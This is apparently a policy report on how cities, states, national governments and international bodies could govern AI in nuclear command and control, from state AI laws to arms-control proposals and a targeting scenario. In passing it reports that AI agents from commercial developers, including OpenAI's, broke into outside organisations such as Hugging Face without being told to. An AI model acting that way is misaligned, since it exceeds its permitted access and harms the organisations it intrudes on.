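Even a prompt accident report would probably come too late to calm a nuclear crisis. Rival forces could be moving within the hour, but Illinois gives the developer 72 hours to notify the state's emergency agency and attorney general. They may then pass the report to the federal government but don't have to. The reports would be more useful for preventing a second accident.

From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check every year whether a large AI developer has followed its own safety plan. The federal government does not yet require this. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking to protect national security. If a developer's plan includes a safeguard against nuclear-weapons advice, the auditor could find out whether the developer actually uses it.

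Cities cannot add much. California law overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot set such rules for the AI companies based there. Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

At the beginning of December 2026, no act of Congress overrode these three laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) identifies the main federal attempts in the previous year as an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

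In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In November 2026 the department moved this work into a larger group, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes.

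The White House said in its March 2026 framework that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The framework would still let states decide how to buy AI for their own use and let local authorities decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Privacy advocates replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

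Federal pressure can stop or weaken a state law without a court victory. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law for the same class of developers, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's broader AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

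The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would, as introduced, stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws require transparency and incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the Democrats' new majorities from January may let Trahan go ahead without him.

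If federal law set only a minimum standard, courts or an agency would have to decide whether federal or state law is stricter. Illinois, for example, requires audits every year, while a House draft of June 2026 would have required them every six months. If Congress adopted the six-month schedule but omitted some of the Illinois reporting duties, the federal law would be stricter on audit frequency and the Illinois law on reporting.

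States can also sue developers under general law. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The lawsuit concerns self-harm and violence, not nuclear weapons, but such an order could affect every later use of a model. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state law in place, so these cases might continue even if Congress overrode the three safety laws.

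### Hawaii's false missile alert

State and local agencies also send emergency warnings, and this went badly wrong in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, during a period of high tension with North Korea. The night supervisor at the state's Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced missile drill just as the day shift took over.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The supervisor telephones the day shift, pretending to be from US Pacific Command. The recorded message includes the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." |
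| 8:07 | A warning officer selects the live alert instead of the test and confirms the choice. Phones across Hawaii show a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. |
| 8:10 | The head of the state's National Guard confirms with Pacific Command that nobody has launched a missile. |
| About 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert. This stops it from reaching more phones but tells people who have already received it nothing. |
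| 8:20 | The agency announces on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat. |
| 8:24 | Governor David Ige repeats the news on Twitter. He later says he did not know his password. |
| About 8:30 | Officials check with the federal emergency agency that they may send a correction through the alert system. |
| 8:45 | A second message tells phone users that the alert was a false alarm. |

The officer later said he had believed the attack was real, although early reports blamed a slip of the mouse. The software let one person send the alert, used similar menus for tests and real warnings, and had no ready-made correction. Three days later, the Japanese broadcaster NHK also sent a false missile warning and corrected it within about five minutes.

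In 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency knew within three minutes that its missile alert was false, but took another 35 minutes to send a correction to phones. The state then required two people to send a missile alert and prepared a cancellation message. In 2019, Congress gave the federal government primary responsibility for warning the public of missiles, so states would normally have fewer chances to make this mistake now.

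A prewritten correction would have worked nearly as well as one that an AI tool drafted in seconds and translated for residents who don't read English well. With either, the staff still wouldn't have known whether they had permission to send it. AI might help more by comparing a draft alert with the military's warning channel and blocking the alert if the two didn't match. That check could also block a true warning if the channel had failed, so an officer would need a way to override it. Letting software send missile alerts by itself would remove the second person Hawaii added to the process after the 2018 false alert.

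An attacker can fake an emergency alert without AI. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that cheap radio equipment could send fake presidential alerts to most of the phones in a stadium. AI would make the deception more convincing, because the attacker could follow the alert with a forged video of the governor or posts from hundreds of invented eyewitnesses. During a real attack, someone could also fake a message cancelling the alert and persuade people to leave their shelters.

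None of this would make a false missile appear on radar, and American nuclear forces did not react to the alert in Hawaii. But a rival might see many people taking shelter and wonder whether their government was preparing to strike first. A state can reduce that danger by withdrawing a false alert quickly and by agreeing in advance how its warning officers will reach the military. It can also tell residents which official channel will carry any correction, though this makes that channel a better target for attackers.

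### Kobe, nuclear-free zones and Faslane

Some local governments have tried to influence nuclear forces directly. In March 1975 the city council of Kobe, Japan, resolved to keep ships with nuclear weapons out of its port. The city has since asked for a certificate that visiting foreign warships carry none. It can refuse a berth because local governments manage most Japanese ports.

Kobe required visiting warships to certify that they carried no nuclear weapons. Several other navies supplied the certificate, but the US navy stayed away for 50 years because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In March 2025 a US minesweeper docked without a certificate after the city accepted other assurances. Kochi Prefecture tried to introduce a similar rule in 1999, but the proposal failed after the Foreign Ministry objected that port visits were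 a matter for national diplomacy.

Kobe's rule kept American navy ships away from its port, but they could still dock at the US bases at Yokosuka and Sasebo. The rule probably did not affect what the ships carried. President George H. W. Bush removed tactical nuclear weapons from American surface ships in 1991 because the Cold War was ending. A port could also ask for a certificate about a ship's AI, but the harbour master would have no way to check it.

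Municipal nuclear-free zones spread in the 1980s. Manchester declared itself one in 1980, and many other British councils followed. In 1982 the government called off Hard Rock, a national civil-defence exercise for nuclear war, because it depended on council staff and too many of these councils refused to join. The next year the government introduced regulations that obliged councils to take part in such exercises.

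Oakland, California, went further than a declaration in 1988, when its voters approved an ordinance restricting nuclear-weapons work in the city. The federal government sued, and in 1990 a federal court struck the ordinance down because it interfered with national defence. Oakland later adopted a narrower law covering its own contracts and investments. A city that banned work on AI for nuclear command would face the same objection, but one that declined to buy from companies doing such work would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. Even buying rules have limits, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Massachusetts could not use its purchases to impose its own sanctions on Burma.

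New Zealand's local nuclear-free zones had the largest effect. The councils had no power over visiting ships, but they helped to show national politicians that keeping nuclear ships out was popular. By the 1984 election, more than half of New Zealanders lived in a council area that had declared itself nuclear-free. The Labour Party won that election after promising to keep nuclear ships out, and parliament made the ban law in 1987. The United States suspended its security commitment to New Zealand over the ban.

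Scotland has hosted Britain's nuclear submarines for decades without being able to remove them. The navy bases the submarines at Faslane, near Glasgow, and stores their warheads at nearby Coulport. In 2007 the Scottish Parliament voted 71 to 16, with 39 abstentions, against replacing the Trident missile system, but the British government went ahead with new submarines. An independent Scotland could have ordered the submarines to leave, and the Scottish National Party promised before the 2014 independence referendum to seek their removal, but voters chose to stay in the United Kingdom.

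Scottish authorities have had more success obtaining information. In 2025 Scotland's information commissioner forced the release of environmental records showing that old pipes at Coulport had burst and that radioactive water had leaked into the sea. The records came from pollution oversight, which is devolved to Scotland. No comparable Scottish agency checks software, and the UK government could refuse to tell the Scottish Parliament whether the submarines' communications use AI.

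### City networks and resolutions

Mayors for Peace, a network led by Hiroshima, has campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1982 and has more than 8,000 member cities. Cities can also sign the Cities Appeal of ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, to ask their national governments to join the treaty that bans these weapons. Paris, Berlin and Washington, D.C. have signed. The appeal is a few sentences long and does not mention AI.

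The US Conference of Mayors, which represents larger American cities, has repeatedly adopted resolutions supporting nuclear disarmament. No known resolution of the conference or appeal by Mayors for Peace deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks on 5 October 2026, but it is unclear whether nuclear weapons came up.

City resolutions have addressed the shortage of time for nuclear decisions, a problem AI could ease or worsen. Dozens of American cities and several state legislatures, including California's in 2018, have endorsed the Back from the Brink campaign's requests that the United States take its missiles off hair-trigger alert and end the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Either change would probably protect better against a mistaken AI warning than another promise of human control. Mayors could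 add a request about AI, such as that officers always be able to see sensor data that no AI has processed.

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for federal AI safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework for AI Development* (2026). They cited the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and wanted states to keep their power to oversee the industry.

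### The case for and against local action

The view that local action is merely symbolic fits much of this record. Scotland still hosts the submarines, a court overturned Oakland's ordinance, and thousands of member cities have not persuaded any nuclear-armed state to join the ban treaty. A mayor who signs an appeal may also lead residents to think the city has made them safer. The objection is even stronger for AI in nuclear command, because the state laws closest to the subject exclude lawful federal activity.

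Opponents also argue that state AI laws do harm. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warned that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small companies. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. His complaint is reasonable for AI law as a whole, but the three safety laws put their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million and use almost the same definitions.

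Those definitions are also the best evidence that states can set standards. The House draft of June 2026 defined catastrophic risk by the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California had enacted them nine months earlier. If Congress copies the states, it could also copy their exclusion of lawful federal activity. States adopted that exclusion because they lacked power over the Pentagon, but it would then limit Congress, which has that power.

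Fiefia, one of the states' strongest defenders, argues that they should keep powers over matters such as fraud and deepfakes but leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Nuclear war is one such risk, and this division makes sense where the federal government acts. Until Congress passes a law, though, state reports and audits may be the only compulsory outside check on whether a large American developer follows its own safety plan.

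Public pressure is harder to measure. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but these voters may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills. New Zealand's councils won a demand that their national government could meet by closing its harbours to certain ships. American cities would need an equally specific demand about nuclear command, such as the ban on AI launch decisions that senators have already proposed.

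## Which level arms control, AI policy and security studies target, and why

Specialists in arms control, AI policy and security studies recommend action at different levels of government, mainly because they worry about different events. Arms-control specialists study how governments limit weapons by agreement. AI-policy specialists propose rules for the people who build and sell AI, while security-studies scholars try to explain why states fight and how wars escalate. The fields overlap, and some of the sharpest disagreements are between people in the same field.

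### Arms control

Daryl Kimball set out the Arms Control Association's position in July 2026 at a conference of Nobel laureates near Rome. He called changeable national policies and executive orders "inadequate" and said nobody could count on the heads of AI companies either. He wants new national laws, and he wants nuclear-armed states to commit to keeping human control and building "firebreaks" into their command systems. A firebreak is an automatic barrier that stops a process from leading to nuclear use unless a person approves. For example, early-warning AI would have no physical connection to launch systems. Kimball would also bar AI from selecting nuclear targets, including during a war.

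These states would report regularly to a standing group of government experts, and the Arms Control Association's September editorial adds independent audits. Both would require access that no nuclear-armed state now gives to outsiders. Kimball also proposes a freeze on strategic launchers, of which the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 and China about 550. Satellites could largely check that freeze, but not a firebreak. The details of firebreaks are also unfinished. The association and two partners will draw up a menu of policies and test them in tabletop exercises, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*.

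The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that the laureates called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. Such a treaty would have to define "reckless". The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) is more concrete about nuclear posture, asking states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time, stop relying on launch on warning and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Most of these steps would make a false alarm less dangerous, whether or not AI caused it.

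At SIPRI, Su and colleagues give national measures a larger role. They consider a dedicated forum on AI and nuclear weapons "not realistic" while nuclear-armed states distrust one another and differ widely in technology. They expect governments to do much of the practical work through their own safety standards and supplier contracts, because the systems are so sensitive. For example, a defence regulator could apply the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act inside classified programmes. Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems. This could be useful, but an attacker who learned how to trigger it could blind a warning centre.

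The two positions overlap. Kimball also wants national laws, and Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an achievable near-term goal. They add that the ban might have to cover autonomous vehicles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so that states could not evade it by calling a system conventional. Kimball and Su and colleagues differ mainly on how far to rely on national policies, which Kimball distrusts because the next leader can cancel them.

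In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR takes a more modest international approach, proposing confidence-building measures to reduce the risks of AI. She separates faults in the technology, such as software that fails or is deceived by an attacker, from effects on relations between states, such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Confidence-building measures require less trust than a treaty, but a government can stay out of them without legal consequences.

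Arms-control specialists also disagree about where to hold the talks. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025) proposes that NPT members start with a technical subject such as the use of AI in safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Alvira quotes, warned that official multilateral talks on AI could undermine agreement on reducing nuclear risk. The failure of the 2026 review conference doesn't settle the argument, because the AI passage removed from its draft concerned nuclear command, the subject Alvira had expected to meet resistance.

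### AI policy

Proposals aimed at developers mostly concern what a model might help an outsider do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, has examined whether models could help an attacker find weak points in a nuclear facility by combining scattered public information about its layout, operations and suppliers. It calls its findings preliminary and notes that the same abilities matter for other infrastructure. This research could improve the tests companies run before releasing a model, but it has little bearing on how an army later uses it.

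At the national level, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a common method for assessing AI before it enters the US nuclear command system. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), several Pentagon offices and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the method together. The Pentagon's chief AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council. All these bodies could obtain the secret information they needed. However, STRATCOM would help write the method and apply it to software it wants to use, so an inspector from outside the command would still be valuable.

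*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposes an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect and audit the most capable AI projects. The comparison has limits, because IAEA inspectors can track uranium by weighing it but have no equivalent measure for a model, and nobody can be sure how many copies of it exist. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* lists similar objections, including that states don't control AI and that there are no reliable ways to verify promises about it, but still urges nuclear experts to adapt their tools.

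The UN has created much weaker institutions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a scientific panel of 40 members and a global dialogue on AI governance, both restricted to non-military uses. The panel could therefore study a commercial model but would have no mandate to study its use in a military targeting cell. Governments also seem less prepared to discuss military AI in general than autonomous weapons. When the secretary-general asked for views on military AI, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier.

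### "Superintelligence Strategy" and its critics

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They fear that a country could use superintelligence to dominate others or could lose control of it. Under their strategy, governments would deter one another from racing for dominance, keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces, for instance by making more chips at home.

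Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a deterrent they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state aggressively tried to gain control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, continue with cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they propose that states clarify how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and develop ways to inspect one another's projects.

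The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear-armed state can retaliate after an attack. Under the AI strategy, a government would have to act before its rival succeeded, relying on intelligence about a project whose progress is hard to see. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, also criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

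An example with invented numbers shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose a rival has 1,000 large AI projects and 5% of them are dangerous. If intelligence agencies recognise 80% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 10% of the others, they will flag 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If their government attacked every flagged project, about 70% of its attacks would be mistakes, and it would still miss ten dangerous projects. Each attack on a nuclear-armed rival would also carry some risk of a wider war.

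Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives are worse. A government that believed a rival was about to gain lasting control over it might take great risks, so some threat of sabotage may exist whether or not anyone recommends it. But that is a better argument for making AI projects easier to observe than for preparing to bomb them. The strategy is also hard to combine with proposals for an inspection agency, because a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres.

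### Security studies

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks, and recommended that nuclear-armed states agree on human control. In 2026 they told War on the Rocks that the promise by the United States and China was "a valuable first step". An AI Frontiers article argues that armed forces are unlikely to bring AI into nuclear decisions, because they adopt it to save money, time or staff, and nuclear warfighting does not face those pressures. This argument is convincing for money and staff but less so for time, since a president may have only minutes to decide.

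Other work in the field concerns conventional weapons. The literature that SIPRI reviews separates inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, from deliberate and accidental escalation. The remedy depends on the type. Leaders can use a hotline to explain an accident, and war planners can avoid targets whose destruction would cross a threshold. Neither would do much to stop a leader who has decided that striking first is the best option. To hold back, that leader would need to believe that enough of their country's weapons would survive an attack.

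*Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, describes two ways in which attacks on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, such as early-warning satellites, could cause inadvertent escalation to nuclear use, even if the attacker had only conventional aims. The victim might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. Or it might fear that it was losing its ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and act while it still could. Acton considered unilateral reform the only feasible starting point. Each government would make sure that someone considered these risks when it planned wars, bought weapons and made decisions in a crisis. Agreed limits on threatening behaviour might follow.

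HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) adds that AI can speed up military operations, which would leave less time to notice such a mistake. AI's effect on first strikes is more disputed, because large and varied arsenals still seem likely to survive a first strike.

| Proposal | Risk | Level | Instrument | Evidence offered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association | Loss of effective human control | Nuclear-armed states together, supported by national law | Binding commitment, firebreaks, reports and audits | Research on automation bias, and commanders' statements | How auditors would get into secret systems |
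| Su and colleagues | Errors in NC3, and fear for retaliatory forces | National, alongside talks and agreements between states | Safety standards, rules of conduct, hotlines | Official statements and expert studies | How a rival would know that a state met its own standards |
| Puscas, UNIDIR | Technical faults, miscalculation and proliferation | International | Confidence-building measures | Technical and policy studies | What to do about states that stay out |
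| Frontier Model Forum | Attackers find weak points in nuclear facilities | Developers | Research that can guide testing | Preliminary expert judgement | Military use of the models |
| Federation of American Scientists | Hasty use of AI in American NC3 | National | Shared risk assessment | Policy analysis | An assessor independent of the users |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Uncontrolled superintelligence | International | Inspection agency | Comparison with the IAEA | Access to secret military projects |
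| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A rival dominates through AI or loses control of it | National | Threat of sabotage, and controls on chips | Comparison with nuclear deterrence | A reliable way to know when to act |
| Scharre and Depp | Mistakes by AI in nuclear operations | Nuclear-armed states | Promise of human control | Analysis of AI's strengths and faults | Conventional weapons near nuclear forces |
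| Acton | Conventional attacks on dual-use systems | National first, agreements later | Reform of war planning and weapons buying | Study of American early-warning systems | The language models of the 2020s |

None of these nine proposals gives the main role to a state, province or city. This is understandable for nuclear command, but it means specialists have hardly studied what state AI laws could contribute.

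### Five tests for choosing a level

Five questions help to decide which level of government should handle a particular risk:

- **Legal authority:** can it compel the people who would have to act?
- **Reach of the harm:** does it represent most of the people who would suffer?
- **Access to information:** can it learn how the system works and how people use it?
- **Checking compliance:** can it find out whether they obeyed?
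- **Speed:** can it act before the harm happens?

| Level | Legal authority | Reach of the harm | Information | Checking | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN and treaty conferences | Weak over states that object | Nearly the whole world | Mostly what states volunteer | Poor for software | Months or years |
| Two rival governments | As much as they give each other | Both populations, but no others | Partial | Good for visible conduct, poor for software | Years for an agreement, minutes for a hotline |
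| One nuclear-armed government | Strong over its own forces | Its own population | Best | Good if the inspectors are independent | Minutes to years |
| State, province or city | Over companies and residents, unless national law prevails | A small part | Some from developers, almost none from armed forces | Possible for developers | Days for a report, years for a law |

The tests often favour different bodies. A nuclear war could harm people everywhere, which favours the United Nations, but a failure inside a warning centre requires someone who can intervene within minutes. Legal authority deserves the most weight, since a body without it can only persuade. Representing the victims well gives a body a good claim to be heard, but it cannot make up for having no power over the people who cause the harm.

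### The international argument

The argument for international action is that the effects of nuclear war cross borders and a state that restrains itself alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so states must act together.

According to SIPRI, even a limited nuclear exchange would probably have devastating humanitarian and environmental effects around the world. This gives people in Mexico or Kiribati a stake in how the United States and Russia use AI, but it does not give their governments any control over that use.

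Whether restraint harms a government's interests depends on what the government gives up. The numbers in the table below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the government making the choice.

| The government's choice | If its rival shows the same restraint | If its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI targeting away from the rival's nuclear forces | 3 | 0 |
| Use AI targeting against them | 4 | 1 |
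| Let warning officers see unprocessed sensor data | 4 | 2 |
| Show them only the AI's assessment | 3 | 1 |

Each government does better by using AI targeting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement can help if each side can detect and respond to violations. With sensor data, a government does better by keeping the safeguard even if its rival does nothing, so it has no reason to wait for a treaty. A frightened government might value speed enough to score the last two rows differently, and then that safeguard would need an agreement too.

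The conclusion that states must act together therefore holds for only some kinds of restraint, and it does not show how many states have to take part. Two rivals may be enough for a rule about their own forces, but they would still have to agree on what the rule covers. Su and colleagues report that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure for warning, planning, decisions and orders.

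### The national argument

Some people argue that nuclear-armed governments must act first, at the national level, because only operators can change nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and secrecy keeps outsiders away from them.

The armed forces that operate the system are almost the only ones who can change it. A supplier can alter a model in its next version and an intruder can tamper with one, but the armed forces decide what to install and how much to rely on it. Resolutions, contracts and state laws can change a warning centre only if the armed forces cooperate.

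Secrecy is a weaker premise for national action, because it hides software much better than conduct. A rival can watch missiles leave their garrisons and study military exercises, and an ally that hosts a radar can ask what happens to the radar's data. Secrecy also keeps out critics at home, and a legislature that learns nothing about an AI system cannot correct the armed forces' mistakes. The case for national action therefore also supports appointing inspectors who have security clearance and do not report to the system's users.

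If operators must make the changes, they have to act first inside their own command systems. Acton's recommendation to begin with unilateral reform supports this. Kimball's objection applies later, when a new leader may undo the reform. A statute or an agreement could make that harder.

But the argument doesn't apply when one government creates a danger for another. China, for example, can make its own warning centres safer, but it can't change American software that might send conventional missiles towards Chinese nuclear launchers. The United States could change it, but may be reluctant to, because it would be giving up a military advantage partly for China's benefit.

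### The subnational argument

The argument for action by states and provinces is that commercial models are a source of risk and national rules are missing, so states and provinces may set their own.

The first premise has good support, at least in general. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, list new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces first among the risks from commercial innovation. In 2026, commercial developers' AI agents broke into outside organisations without being told to. The evidence on nuclear facilities is thinner. The Frontier Model Forum calls its findings on them preliminary, and nobody has shown that a commercial model has endangered nuclear command.

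The premise that rules are missing is true of the United States, where no federal statute yet requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results. It is less true of Europe, where the AI Act already regulates general-purpose models in civilian use.

California, New York and Illinois have shown that states may fill part of this gap by regulating AI developers, as long as Congress does not override their laws. But those laws barely touch military use, where the gap in the rules is largest, so they do not show that states can make nuclear command safer.

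### A commercial model for conventional targeting

Suppose the Pentagon buys a commercial AI model to help plan a conventional war in the western Pacific. The model analyzes satellite images and recommends which missile launchers to attack. Some of the launchers carry China's DF-26, a missile that can have a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The model could cause the United States to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons by mistake, even though nobody has put AI into nuclear command and an officer approves each strike.

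In a hypothetical area with 100 launchers, 20 have nuclear warheads. If the model distinguishes nuclear from conventional launchers 90% of the time, and American forces attack every launcher it labels conventional, they will hit 72 conventional launchers and two nuclear ones. If the two kinds look identical and the model is only guessing, they will hit 40 conventional launchers and ten nuclear ones, half of the nuclear force in the area. China has an incentive to make the launchers look alike because this protects the nuclear ones from a deliberate attack, but it also makes an accidental attack more likely. A Chinese commander who lost ten nuclear launchers in a day might well conclude that the United States was trying to disarm China.

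The United States and China already use AI close to each other's forces. Su and colleagues mention an Australian, British and American test of AI for tracking Chinese submarines by sonar. They also mention a Chinese radar satellite, thought to carry AI processors, that captured images of the American naval base at Norfolk, Virginia.

| Who could act | Before a crisis | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
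| United Nations | Ask states to explain how they keep AI targeting away from nuclear forces | Offer mediation; the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council | Request an account of what happened |
| United States and China together | Agree on protected areas and a hotline | Explain strikes and warn of mistakes | Revise the areas after an incident |
| US government | Test the model, restrict its targets or refuse to buy it | Suspend it or narrow its area of use within minutes | Investigate, retrain staff or withdraw the model |
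| American state | Regulate the developer's civilian work | Almost nothing | Probably nothing, if the federal use was lawful |
| Developer | Publish error rates and negotiate limits in the contract | Help if the military asks | Correct faults that the military reports |

Before a crisis, the Pentagon could follow Acton's advice and add an officer who understands nuclear escalation to the targeting team. That officer could mark areas where the model must not recommend a strike, and could insist on evidence other than the model's label. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would probably not require any of this, because the model only advises an officer, but Congress could require it.

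The United States and China could also agree on protected areas. Su and colleagues suggest drawing on a 1989 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to prevent dangerous military activities. It allowed them to designate areas where their forces would take special care, and it prohibited harmful interference with each other's command networks. It applied only in peacetime, and a wartime version would be harder to negotiate. China could also misuse a protected area by filling it with conventional missiles. The two governments might therefore protect only a few nuclear missile garrisons and not the areas where those missiles patrol.

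Such a rule would be much easier to check than a rule about the model, because China could see whether missiles had landed inside the area. It would not need to know which company made the software or whether the Pentagon used AI at all. The United Nations could encourage such agreements, though its discussions of military AI were still largely exploratory in 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues. A state legislature could require the developer to test the civilian version of its model, but it could not decide what American forces may attack.

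Once fighting began, only the two national governments could act fast enough to matter. An American commander could order planners to stop using the model near the garrisons, and Washington could tell Beijing that it had struck a nuclear launcher by mistake. Beijing would have reason to doubt the message, but it could watch whether the strikes stopped. The developer might not even know that the military was using its model, and if the software refused a request during an operation, that could also cause confusion.

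After the crisis, investigators would need the model's recommendations, the images it used and a record of who approved each strike, all of which the Pentagon would hold. Congress could demand them, and the developer could correct the model if the Pentagon shared enough of the evidence. China would know which launchers it had lost but not why the United States had chosen them, so it would have to judge any American explanation mainly by whether similar strikes happened again.
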